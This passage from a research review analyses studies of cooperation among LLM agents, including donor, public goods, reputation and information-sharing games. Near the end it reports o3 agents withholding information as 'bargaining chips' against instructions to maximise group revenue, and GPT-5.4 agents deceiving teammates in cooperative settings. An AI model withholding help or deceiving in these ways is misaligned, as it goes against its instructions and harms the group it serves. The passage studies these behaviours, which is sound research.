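Vallinder and Hughes also ran a version with costly punishment, in which a donor can give up some of its units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's average resources rose, Gemini's fell substantially, and GPT-4o's changed little, with one chart showing a small increase. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%. Claude agents therefore punished about four times in the 7,200 encounters across five runs, which can hardly have improved their results directly. They may have been more generous because the prompt warned that others might punish them. The gain may also partly reflect the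 large variation between runs.

It is also unclear how much of Claude's improvement came from generous agents surviving more often. Surviving agents had been more generous than eliminated ones in six generations of Claude's best run and two of GPT-4o's, but Vallinder and Hughes call this selection effect quite weak. They also found that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Claude may simply tend to make a strategy more generous whenever it rewrites one.

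Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, point out this problem and control for it in their own experiment, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solve arithmetic problems and successful agents' prompts get copied and rewritten. In the control, the agents that disappear and the prompts that get copied are chosen at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, although the change wasn't statistically significant with ten runs. A donor game with random survival would show whether Claude agents become more generous even when generosity brings no advantage.

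### Do stronger models build better norms?

The experiment shows that the models differ, but not that stronger models work out better norms. It tested only three models, each from a different developer, so training could explain the differences as well as capability could.

The ranking doesn't fit a simple capability trend either. Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated more than GPT-4o, even though it was by far the cheapest model, at $0.09 per run compared with $6.90 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate of the original models in GovSim but came last here. Hughes said on the podcast that he had half expected all three models to behave similarly, because developers were competing on much the same benchmarks.

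GPT-4o's small donations don't clearly show a lack of competence. The agents know that only the best half will survive, and each unit a donor gives makes a rival two units richer. They also know that the game has a final round, but not when it will come. An agent that reasons well about its own interest could decide to give very little.

Vallinder also tried changing GPT-4o's prompt. The agents cooperated when he told them to, and giving them all a personality that he expected to favor cooperation also helped a lot. Hints that others would return their cooperation had surprisingly little effect. None of these changes reproduced Claude's upward trend, in which agents became more cooperative from one generation to the next.

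Claude's success also depended on which models it played with. Vallinder ran one variation that started with four agents of each model and added two of each in every later generation. The mixed group's scores declined over time and ended up only slightly above those of GPT-4o alone. He thinks the GPT-4o agents benefited from the others' generosity at first, and that the others then gave less.

No confirmed rerun of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026 has been found. Two 2026 papers that cite it, *Not a Monolith* and *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, cover newer models and are the most likely places to find one. A useful rerun would compare several models from one family and run each model many more than five times. The code is public, and even the Claude runs cost only about $10 each.

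### Later tests of reputation

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested more directly whether models respond to reputation. An agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger and sees the stranger's recent moves and a public score from −5 to +5. Their measure, the reputation gradient, is the cooperation rate toward high-scoring strangers minus the rate toward low-scoring ones. It is 0 if reputation makes no difference and 1 if the agent always cooperates with high scorers and never with low scorers.

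The gradient was 0.532 for three reasoning models and 0.372 for two instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions without first producing a long chain of reasoning. Telling agents that future opponents would see their choice raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points among the reasoning models and 3.9 points among the instruction-tuned models.

These figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two groups of models also come from different developers. The reasoning models were versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Olmo, while the instruction-tuned ones were Llama and Gemma. All five are small, with about 7 to 12 billion parameters. Jung and colleagues report reputation gradients only as group averages, which can hide large differences between models. In their separate test of direct reciprocity, Qwen cooperated 53 percentage points more with generous partners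 than with exploitative ones, but the difference for Olmo, also a reasoning model, was only 2 points.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets agents build reputations through gossip. After each donation decision, the recipient sends everyone a message about the donor, in one of five tones. The researchers prove that selfish agents can sustain cooperation this way if the game continues indefinitely and they value each round at least *c*/*b* times as much as the one before. If the game has a known end, or nobody learns what others did, the only stable outcome is that nobody gives. The table shows how often agents gave in the indefinite game.

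| Model | Zhu and colleagues' group | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

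Gossip greatly increased giving for every model. With gossip, the chat models gave 87% of the time on average and the reasoning models 85%, so reasoning brought no general advantage. The grouping is debatable, because it counts Kimi and Qwen as reasoning models, although developers usually use their "Instruct" label for ordinary chat versions. If these two count as chat models, the two remaining reasoning models are at or near 100%, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of supporting cooperation and found contracts and mediators more effective than reputation.

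Zhu and colleagues find a clearer difference between reasoning and chat models when giving isn't in an agent's interest. In games with a known end, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even with gossip, while some chat models gave often. In the indefinite game, cooperation generally rose as agents placed more value on later rounds, especially among the reasoning models. The researchers conclude that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives and not inherently less cooperative. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 allows a comparison within one model. Turning on its thinking mode raised giving from 94% to 100% with gossip, but without gossip its agents never gave in either mode.

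## Public goods games: do reasoning models contribute less?

In the reputation experiments, models with and without reasoning gave about equally often once gossip made giving worthwhile. The main evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation comes from public goods games. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, found that OpenAI's reasoning models contributed less to a shared pool than ordinary chat models did. The gap is large, but the experiment compares different models, so it isn't enough on its own to show that reasoning is the cause. In another experiment, which varied how much a single model reasoned before choosing, the model also cooperated less when it reasoned more.

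### What a contributed token returns

Seven copies of one model play fifteen rounds. In each round every agent gets *e* = 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a pool. The pool grows by a factor *α* = 1.6, and the *N* agents who share it split it equally. An agent that contributes *c* tokens, when everyone's contributions add up to *C*, gets

*π* = (*e* − *c*) + *αC*/*N*.

If all seven agents share one pool, an agent gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes. It loses 0.77 tokens, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. If everyone contributes everything, each agent gets 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But an agent that keeps its 20 tokens while the other six contribute all of theirs ends up with 47.4.

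Before contributing, each agent also chooses between two groups with separate pools. Members of only one group can reward and punish each other after they see the contributions. A reward costs the giver one token and gives the recipient one. A punishment costs one token and takes three from the recipient. Agents get another 20 tokens per round for this stage and keep whatever they don't spend, so the payoffs per round become 52 tokens if everyone contributes fully and 40 if everyone free-rides.

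Separate pools change the incentive slightly because the return on a contribution depends on group size. An agent gets back 0.32 for each token it contributes if five agents share the pool, and 1.6 if it is alone. Without sanctions, free-riding is the better choice for an agent whenever its group has at least two members.

Punishment can reverse this. An agent in a group of seven saves about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing instead of 20. If the other six each spend one token to punish it, the agent loses 18. A selfish agent that expects this should contribute, though each of the six would rather leave the punishing to the others.

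### The results by model

The table gives averages over five runs per model, except for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which were run only once because they were expensive. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much o3-mini reasons before it answers. A free-riding decision is a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Mean contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riding decisions | Payoff per round |
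|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

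All four chat models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. The lowest contribution among the chat models was 13.71 tokens, and the highest among the reasoning models was 12.57. People who played the game this one is based on contributed 18.3 tokens on average, close to Llama's figure.

However, every reasoning model in the table comes from OpenAI, so we can't tell from these results whether other developers' reasoning models would also contribute less. The difference isn't simply between OpenAI and other developers, because the two GPT-4o models are also from OpenAI.

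The study's title calls reasoning models free-riders, which fits some of them better than others. o1-mini contributed at first but ended near zero. o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung between cooperating and free-riding. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept contributing about half of its tokens whatever the others did, which earns less than full cooperation but isn't free-riding.

Contributions also rose with reasoning effort in o3-mini, from 9.28 tokens at low effort to 11.07 at medium and 12.57 at high. If reasoning in general led to free-riding, we would expect the opposite. But the high-effort figure is weak evidence because it comes from a single run and averages many large contributions with many tiny ones.

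Payoffs fell as o3-mini's contributions rose, and the rules of the game explain why. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total. Rewards cancel out, because the recipient gains what the giver pays. Each punishment token destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. If the average agent contributes *c* tokens and spends *p* on punishment, the average payoff is therefore

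40 + 0.6*c* − 4*p*.

GPT-4o almost never punished, and with *p* = 0 the formula predicts 48.2 tokens for it, close to the actual 48.1. For o3-mini, the reported payoffs imply that each agent spent roughly 0.5 tokens per round on punishment at low effort, 1.3 at medium effort and 2.6 at high effort. Of the three effort levels, high effort led to the highest contributions but the lowest earnings. The agents ended up with less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

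The chat models got their results mainly with rewards. Llama's agents gave about 17 reward tokens for every punishment token, whereas people in the original experiment punished more than they rewarded.

### How far the incentives explain the choices

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also changed the rules for the most and least cooperative models, Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, running each variation once. Raising the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5 increases the return on a token from 0.23 to 0.36 when all seven share a pool, so a contributor loses less on each token. Yet o1-mini's contributions fell from 5.39 tokens to 1.43. Llama contributed between 18.7 and 18.8 tokens at multipliers of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.5.

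An agent that weighed the group's gain against its own loss should contribute more when the gain is larger. Llama's steady contributions look more like habit than calculation. One of its agents wrote that contributing everything would maximize the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff, which is wrong unless rewards or punishments make up the difference. The agent also mentioned that a large contribution might earn it rewards, so it may have made a reasonable choice for partly mistaken reasons.

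The chat models also did some reasoning before choosing, since the prompts ask every model to write a justification, which the answer format places before the number of tokens. So the experiment compares models specially trained in long reasoning with models that wrote a short explanation. The prompt doesn't give the agents a goal, but it shows each one its accumulated payoff, and the sample history also lists its rank, which might suggest that the agents are competing.

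### Changing the reasoning of a single model

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) keeps the model fixed and varies the number of reasoning steps. GPT-4o plays one round with three other participants. It has 100 points and can either keep them all or contribute them all to a project that doubles the contributions and splits them equally among the four. Contributing 100 points returns only 50 to the giver, but if all four contribute, each ends with 200 points instead of 100. The prompt gives no goal and describes the best strategy, the level of trust and any future interaction as uncertain.

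GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. The researchers also asked it to write out a set number of reasoning steps first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. With five or six steps, cooperation dropped by about 60%, and adding more steps didn't restore it. With fifteen steps, the cooperation rate was 33%.

They also tried reflection, in which the model sees its first answer and is asked to reflect on it, consider the outcomes and respond again. This reduced cooperation by 57.7%. Asking the model to answer again may suggest that its first answer was wrong, and since that answer was nearly always to contribute, almost any change would reduce cooperation. But with both techniques, GPT-4o cooperated less than it would have if it had simply become unsure and chosen at random, which would have meant cooperating about half the time.

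This is better evidence about reasoning than a comparison between GPT-4o and o1-mini, because the model's size and training stayed the same and the researchers set the number of steps. Something about writing out the steps must have caused the fall.

It is less clear what about the stepwise answers made the difference. They had to follow a structured format, which could have an effect of its own. More importantly, the model can introduce a goal in its steps as well as calculations. In one five-step example, GPT-4o clarifies the objective, works out the consequences of each option, compares them, and finally plans to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The prompt didn't tell it to serve its own interest. The experiment also covers only one model in one game, so we can't tell from it whether other models would respond the same way.

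### Four developers' models with and without reasoning

Li and Shirado also compared four pairs of models across six games, with 100 trials per model in each game. The table shows how often each model cooperated in the two social dilemmas.

| Developer | Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
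| DeepSeek | V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every case, which is some evidence that the effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models, but the size of the drop varied widely. The Claude pair had the smallest drop in the public goods game. It is also the closest to a controlled comparison, because the researchers used the same model and only switched on its thinking mode. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning, and a later section covers recent models that also defect with reasoning switched off.

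In a third game, the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. All four reasoning versions gave less. The average fell from 50 points to 42 for OpenAI's models and from 49 to 28 for DeepSeek's.

The other three games measure whether a model will give up points to punish unfair behavior. In one, the model sees one participant take points from another and can spend 6 of its own points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o punished the taker in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning counterpart in all three games. For DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models, reasoning reduced punishment in one game but raised it in the other two. Reasoning therefore had a more consistent effect on giving than on punishment.

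Cooperation also depends heavily on the set-up. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found that Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated only 8.3% of the time in prisoner's dilemma games that mostly ran for ten rounds, while Li and Shirado found that it cooperated 96% of the time in a single round. DeepSeek-V3 contributed in only 23% of Li and Shirado's public goods trials, but in the game with sanctions it gave 72% of its tokens on average and never free-rode. These differences between two studies of the same model are as large as most of the effects attributed to reasoning.

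### Groups that mix the two kinds of model

Li and Shirado had groups of four agents play a repeated public goods game, running every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1 100 times. Each game lasted ten rounds, but the agents didn't know this in advance. Groups of only GPT-4o kept cooperating at a very high level, while groups of only o1 cooperated about 20% of the time. Groups cooperated less the more o1 agents they had.

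In groups of two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents, GPT-4o began at 95% cooperation and o1 at 20%, and the group's rate eventually settled below 50%. Playing together made GPT-4o less cooperative and o1 more cooperative. So o1 doesn't follow a fixed rule of keeping its points, although it influenced GPT-4o more than GPT-4o influenced it.

In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 agents earned less. Li and Shirado report average earnings of 3,932 points for groups of GPT-4o and 740 for groups of o1. These figures appear to include only the surplus that contributions create for the whole group, since four agents that all contribute for ten rounds produce a surplus of 4,000. If the points that agents receive at the start of each round are included, the averages would be about 198 and 119 points per agent per round. This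 difference is still large, but much smaller than the factor of five between the reported averages.

### How the models' contributions develop compared with people's

When people play a public goods game without sanctions, they typically contribute about half of their endowment in the first round and then less and less. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tests whether models do the same. Four copies of a model play ten rounds, and each contributed point returns 0.4 points to its giver. The paper covers twelve models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, eleven of which completed enough runs of this game to compare.

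Eight of the eleven models contributed close to the human average in the first round, but none did by the last. People end up contributing about 15% of their endowment, whereas seven of the models ended higher than they started, three didn't change, and one declined. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, rose from 55% to 97%. A simple program that contributes in line with what others gave reproduced the human decline, falling from 48% to 7%, so the models' behavior isn't a consequence of the rules.

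In a second version of the game, an agent could give up one point to remove three from another agent. This option raises contributions in human groups, but among the nine models where Bin Tareaf could test the difference, final-round contributions fell in four, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Models that spent more points on punishment tended to have larger falls, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across eleven models. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

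This doesn't prove that heavier punishment caused the larger falls. Bin Tareaf controlled whether punishment was available, but not how much each model used it, and agents may have punished more because contributions were already falling. Several models also contributed nearly everything without punishment, so their contributions had almost no room to rise. Still, in two experiments so far, models spent heavily on punishment and groups did badly, since o3-mini lost much of what its contributions had produced. Paying for enforcement is a doubtful sign of cooperativeness if it leaves the group worse off.

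The benchmark provides little evidence about reasoning models because it includes only one, which completed a single run of the public goods game. Final contributions fell with model size in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, from 100% of the endowment for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to 50% at 14 billion and zero at 32 billion. In Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 family, they rose from 48% at 7 billion to 79% at 14 billion.

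Small changes in presentation also affected contributions about as much as reasoning effort did. When Bin Tareaf gave Qwen2.5-7B its character description as a table instead of a sentence, the model's contributions rose by 21% of the endowment. The gap between o3-mini at low and high reasoning effort is about 16%.

### Paying in before anything comes back

*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games*, a 2026 study, looks at projects that a group must invest in for some time before getting any return, such as building a bridge, whereas most of these games pay out every round. It compares Qwen2.5-7B, chosen for its strong reasoning, with Llama3-8B, chosen for following instructions and acting more on intuition. The Qwen agents gradually began to free-ride and their project stalled, while the Llama agents kept contributing until their project became profitable.

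The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater rationality. But they tested only one model from each of two families, so any difference between Alibaba's and Meta's training would explain the result equally well. Bin Tareaf found a similar gap between the same Qwen model and the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B in the ordinary game, where nobody has to invest before the returns arrive, so Llama models may just tend to contribute more.

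Free-riding may also not be the rational choice here. In the ordinary game an agent always loses by contributing, but in a project with a threshold, an agent whose contribution gets the group over it could gain more than it contributes. Agents that can't tell whether the others will contribute may fail because they can't coordinate rather than because they reason too much. The effect of communication fits this explanation. Specific numerical commitments, which the agents could check, substantially increased cooperation, while vague slogans helped only a little. Groups that mixed different agents were also more likely to escape the deadlock.

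### Does reasoning reveal the better move, or does training favor it?

One explanation for the lower contributions is that working through the payoffs helps a model identify the dominant action, which is to keep its tokens because this earns more whatever the others do. A model that answers immediately may contribute because its training has made helpful and generous answers likely.

The alternative explanation is that reasoning models are disposed to maximize their own score. Developers train them by rewarding correct answers, often in mathematics and programming, which might teach them to treat any task with numbers as something to maximize, even when nobody has asked for that. Relatedly, Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning techniques partly descend from work on poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. That history is speculative, and it doesn't explain why Claude's thinking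 mode made so little difference.

The GPT-4o experiment favors the first explanation, because prompting lowered cooperation without further training. Writing out fifteen reasoning steps lowered GPT-4o's cooperation rate from 96% to 33%, compared with 20% for o1 in the same game. That drop is about four-fifths of the original gap between the two models. Bin Tareaf found an even larger effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 percentage points.

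Newer reasoning models also cooperate when cooperating pays more. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested versions of Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 in a "harmony game", in which each player earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does. All three cooperated every time, and the non-reasoning models didn't. Each condition was run only once, but the result counts against the idea that reasoning in itself makes models uncooperative. The reasoning models may have understood the payoffs better, or they may have been trained to maximize them, and the result is consistent with both.

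However, in a game with no stated goal, a model that knows which action earns it more points still needs a reason to prefer its own points to the group's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed 93% of the time with thinking switched on. The payoffs in that game are simple, so Claude probably worked them out and contributed anyway. If so, the first explanation also needs some account of disposition.

Reasoning can also give a model a reason to cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models play a prisoner's dilemma after learning how similar the other player is to them. If two players are similar enough, each has some reason to expect the other to make the same choice, and mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. The models generally switched to full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity, and more reasoning effort brought their behavior closer to the theory. This was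 much harder to achieve in a public goods game with more than two players.

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what the reasoning contains. Groups of two or three agents play four repeated games, including a public goods game, for up to 500 rounds. Each round has a 99% chance of being followed by another, and the agents are told to aim for long-term rewards, so cooperating can serve an agent's own interest. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the agents saw more past rounds. Llama-4-Scout's cooperation in the public goods game fell from 82.6% when it saw the last two rounds to 45.8% when it saw the last eighty. Removing the written reasoning often reduced the decline.

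Reasoning reduced cooperation even in games where defection wasn't clearly the better choice, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning merely reveals the dominant action. In settings where cooperation persisted, the agents wrote more about the long term in their reasoning and less about past moves and risk.

Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. When the model could see eighty rounds of history, its cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points across the four games, three of which were not in the training examples. Its general abilities, measured on tests of mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, didn't suffer. The researchers selected the examples for their style of reasoning, not their final choice, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate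 directly rather than through the reasoning.

Training can therefore change how much a model cooperates while its capability stays about the same. No one has tested whether the usual training of reasoning models pushes them toward maximizing their own score. A direct test would start from one chat model and train several reasoning versions to the same ability, rewarding some for individual success and others for group success. If all the versions stopped contributing in a one-round game with no stated goal, the likely cause would be the calculation itself. If only the versions rewarded for individual success stopped contributing, the likely cause would be the training.

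## Helping at no cost: separating unwillingness from incompetence

A model may contribute little in a public goods game simply because it understands the payoffs. Yadav and colleagues removed this reason for holding back by making help free and telling the agents to maximize the group's total revenue. Some models still finished only a small fraction of the tasks they could have, and OpenAI's o3 did much worse than the less capable o3-mini. The researchers then tried to determine whether such models were unwilling to help or unable to do the work.

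### The task and its incentives

Ten copies of one model play office colleagues for 20 rounds. The game contains 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a region's market data, and each agent starts with a different set. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces drawn at random from the 100, so at the start an agent almost always needs pieces that others hold.

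Agents act once per round, in random order. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times. Senders keep a copy of whatever they send, and a public directory shows who holds what. Agents can also send a false value, which reduces the recipient's revenue from the task and costs the sender nothing.

A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. If agent *i* submits *x*ᵢ tasks, its own revenue is

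*R*ᵢ = 10,000 *x*ᵢ.

The number of pieces an agent sends doesn't appear in this formula, so an agent that pursues only its own revenue has no direct reason to send or withhold them. The group's revenue is the sum of all the *R*ᵢ, which rises whenever a piece helps someone finish a task. An agent that follows its instructions should therefore always send what others ask for.

The set-up still leaves possible motives for withholding. A selfish agent wants the others to answer its own requests, so it might keep a piece back to trade. The prompt also includes a "Revenue Board" showing every agent's earnings, and an agent that wants to finish ahead of the others does better if they complete fewer tasks. Both motives go against the instructions, but a model could still adopt them in this situation.

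### Where the ceiling of 204 tasks comes from

Yadav and colleagues measure each model against a simple policy that they call perfect play: request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit a task as soon as it is complete. An agent requests pieces in one round and submits the task in the next, and it can start requesting pieces for the replacement task only in the round after that. Each task therefore takes two rounds. With ten agents, two tasks each and 20 rounds, this gives

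10 × 2 × (20/2) = 200 tasks.

In the simulation, perfect play completed 204 tasks on average. The few extra tasks come from pieces spreading through the group. An agent that holds half of all the pieces has about a 1 in 16 chance of already having all four that a new task requires, in which case it can submit the task without asking anyone.

This ceiling assumes one sensible policy, but the rules allow a better one. Nothing limits the number of requests, so in the first round every agent could ask for all the pieces it lacks, whether or not it needs them yet. If everyone answered, all ten agents would hold all 100 pieces by the end of the second round. Each could then submit two tasks per turn, for a total of at least 360. So a model that scores 80% of the ceiling answers requests well, but it falls far short of the highest revenue available to the group.

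### The baseline results

The table gives averages over five runs for each model, and all the models were released in 2025. "Requests answered" counts truthful replies, and it can exceed 100% because some agents also send pieces that nobody requested. "Ready tasks submitted" is the share of tasks an agent submitted out of those for which it held all four pieces.

| Model | Tasks | Share of ceiling | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted |
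|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 50.4% | 94.6% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 30.5% | 65.9% | 67.9% |
| o3 | 34.4 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 5.8% | 77.0% | 11.0% |

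GPT-4.1-mini answered most requests but submitted only about one in nine of the tasks it could have. Submissions must follow an exact format, so formatting errors may explain part of this shortfall. GPT-5-mini, by contrast, submitted nearly every task it could but answered fewer than half of the requests.

o3's low score is harder to explain by refusals alone. It answered a larger share of requests than DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5-mini, yet completed less than half as many tasks as either. Its agents also left more than half of their ready tasks unsubmitted and exchanged 29 messages per completed task, compared with about 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

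Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been closer to its practical limit than 78.9% suggests, because the random order of turns can delay answers. An agent that has already acted can't answer a new request until the next round, by which time the agent that asked may have acted again. If four different agents hold the missing pieces, at least one answer will arrive too late about half the time, and the task will take three rounds instead of two. At the resulting average of 2.5 rounds per task, fully cooperative agents would finish about 160 tasks, almost exactly as many as Gemini did. Perfect play presumably avoids this delay because the harness handles both the requests and the replies.

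### Automating one side of the exchange

To separate competence from willingness to cooperate, Yadav and colleagues ran two more versions of the game. In one, the harness automatically asks the listed holders for every missing piece each round, and the agents decide whether to send it. The researchers treat a low score in this version as a failure to cooperate. In the other, the harness answers every request truthfully, and the agents only have to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. A low score in that version indicates a lack of competence.

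| Model | Baseline | Requests automatic | Fulfillment automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

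Agents running o3 reach 94.9% of the ceiling when they don't have to rely on each other's replies, which shows they can request pieces and submit tasks. When they have to send pieces to each other, they reach only 15.2%. GPT-5-mini and o3-mini follow the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents do the reverse. They send what others need but are poor at getting what they need themselves. The baseline scores alone would hide this difference, because Flash (30.5%) and GPT-5-mini (38.6%) score similarly.

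But the decomposition doesn't explain the comparison that Yadav and colleagues emphasize most. In the baseline game, o3-mini completes three times as many tasks as o3. In the two automated versions, the models score nearly the same, at 17.2% and 15.2% with automatic requests and 92.1% and 94.9% with automatic fulfillment. If these versions measured the two abilities that determine the baseline score, o3 and o3-mini should have had similar baseline scores too.

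### Why did o3-mini do worse with automatic requests?

In the baseline game, o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests, so its appearance among the least cooperative models is odd. Even more oddly, taking a job away from its agents cut their output from 103 tasks to 35. If the agents were simply unwilling to share, they should have done poorly in the baseline game too.

The appendix gives more detailed figures but does not explain them. With automatic requests, o3-mini's response rate fell to 76.5%, and the share of ready tasks it submitted fell from 95.4% to 60.7%.

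A lower response rate reduces task completion disproportionately, because a task needs all of its pieces. If a task depends on four requests and each is answered independently, all four are answered 80% of the time at a response rate of 94.6%, but only 34% of the time at 76.5%. If the agents then submit 60.7% of the tasks that are ready, they complete about 21% of all tasks, not far from the observed 17.2%. The calculation is crude because it ignores repeated requests, but it shows how a model can answer three-quarters of all requests and still complete few tasks.

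It also shows that withholding information isn't the whole problem. Submitting a task helps both the agent and the group, so even an agent that wanted to keep information to itself would still benefit from submitting. Since o3-mini's agents often failed to submit, automatic requests must have disrupted them in some other way. The harness may produce many more requests than the agents would have made, causing them to lose track of what has arrived. Or an agent that no longer asks for pieces may pay less attention to its own tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 handled the same set-up well, so either problem would be one of competence, even though this version of the game was supposed to isolate cooperation.

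The evidence that o3-mini is unwilling to help is therefore weak. The case against o3 is stronger, because its agents also wrote about withholding.

### What the agents wrote

The prompt requires agents to add a field called "private_thoughts" to every reply, in which they explain their strategy for the turn. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries for set phrases. They counted an entry as "hard defection" if it mentioned withholding, leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They left out ambiguous phrases such as "wait for response".

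By this measure, 39.3% of o3's entries contain hard defection, compared with 8.1% for GPT-5-mini, 2.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and at most 0.3% for the other five models. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the rules don't require agents to trade. Words about markets and bargaining appear 27 times per 1,000 words in o3's entries and 14 times in GPT-5-mini's, but less than once in Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a typical Gemini entry, the agent plans to answer others' requests first to build goodwill.

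For o3-mini the rate is 0.1%, which is more evidence that its agents weren't deliberately uncooperative. However, the runs behind this rate averaged 27.2 tasks, compared with 102.8 in o3-mini's baseline runs. The averages for several other models also differ from their baselines, so some entries seem to come from runs other than those in the main results.

Searching for phrases can also misclassify explanations. The word "leverage" counts as hard defection on its own, but a model might write that it will leverage its data to help the team. Such cases could inflate o3's rate somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain most of the gap between 39% and zero. More fundamentally, as Yadav and colleagues acknowledge, an explanation that a model writes on request may not describe what produced its choice.

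In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues ask a related question about studies of deception, which is whether private plans reveal something about the agents or are produced by the test itself. They placed GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation whose prompts never mentioned deception or strategy. Agents with fully aligned goals still deceived in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for agents with competing goals. So a newer model also behaves in ways that shared goals don't explain.

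### Does capability predict cooperation?

Yadav and colleagues conclude that more capable models don't cooperate better. They found a correlation of *r* = 0.16 between models' Chatbot Arena ratings and their shares of the ceiling, where 0 means no linear trend and 1 a perfect upward one.

With eight models, this estimate is very uncertain. The standard way to calculate a confidence interval is to convert *r* to

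*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* models. Here *z* is 0.161 and the standard error is 1/√5, or 0.447. The 95% interval for *z* therefore runs from −0.715 to 1.038, and converting back gives an interval for *r* from about −0.61 to 0.78.

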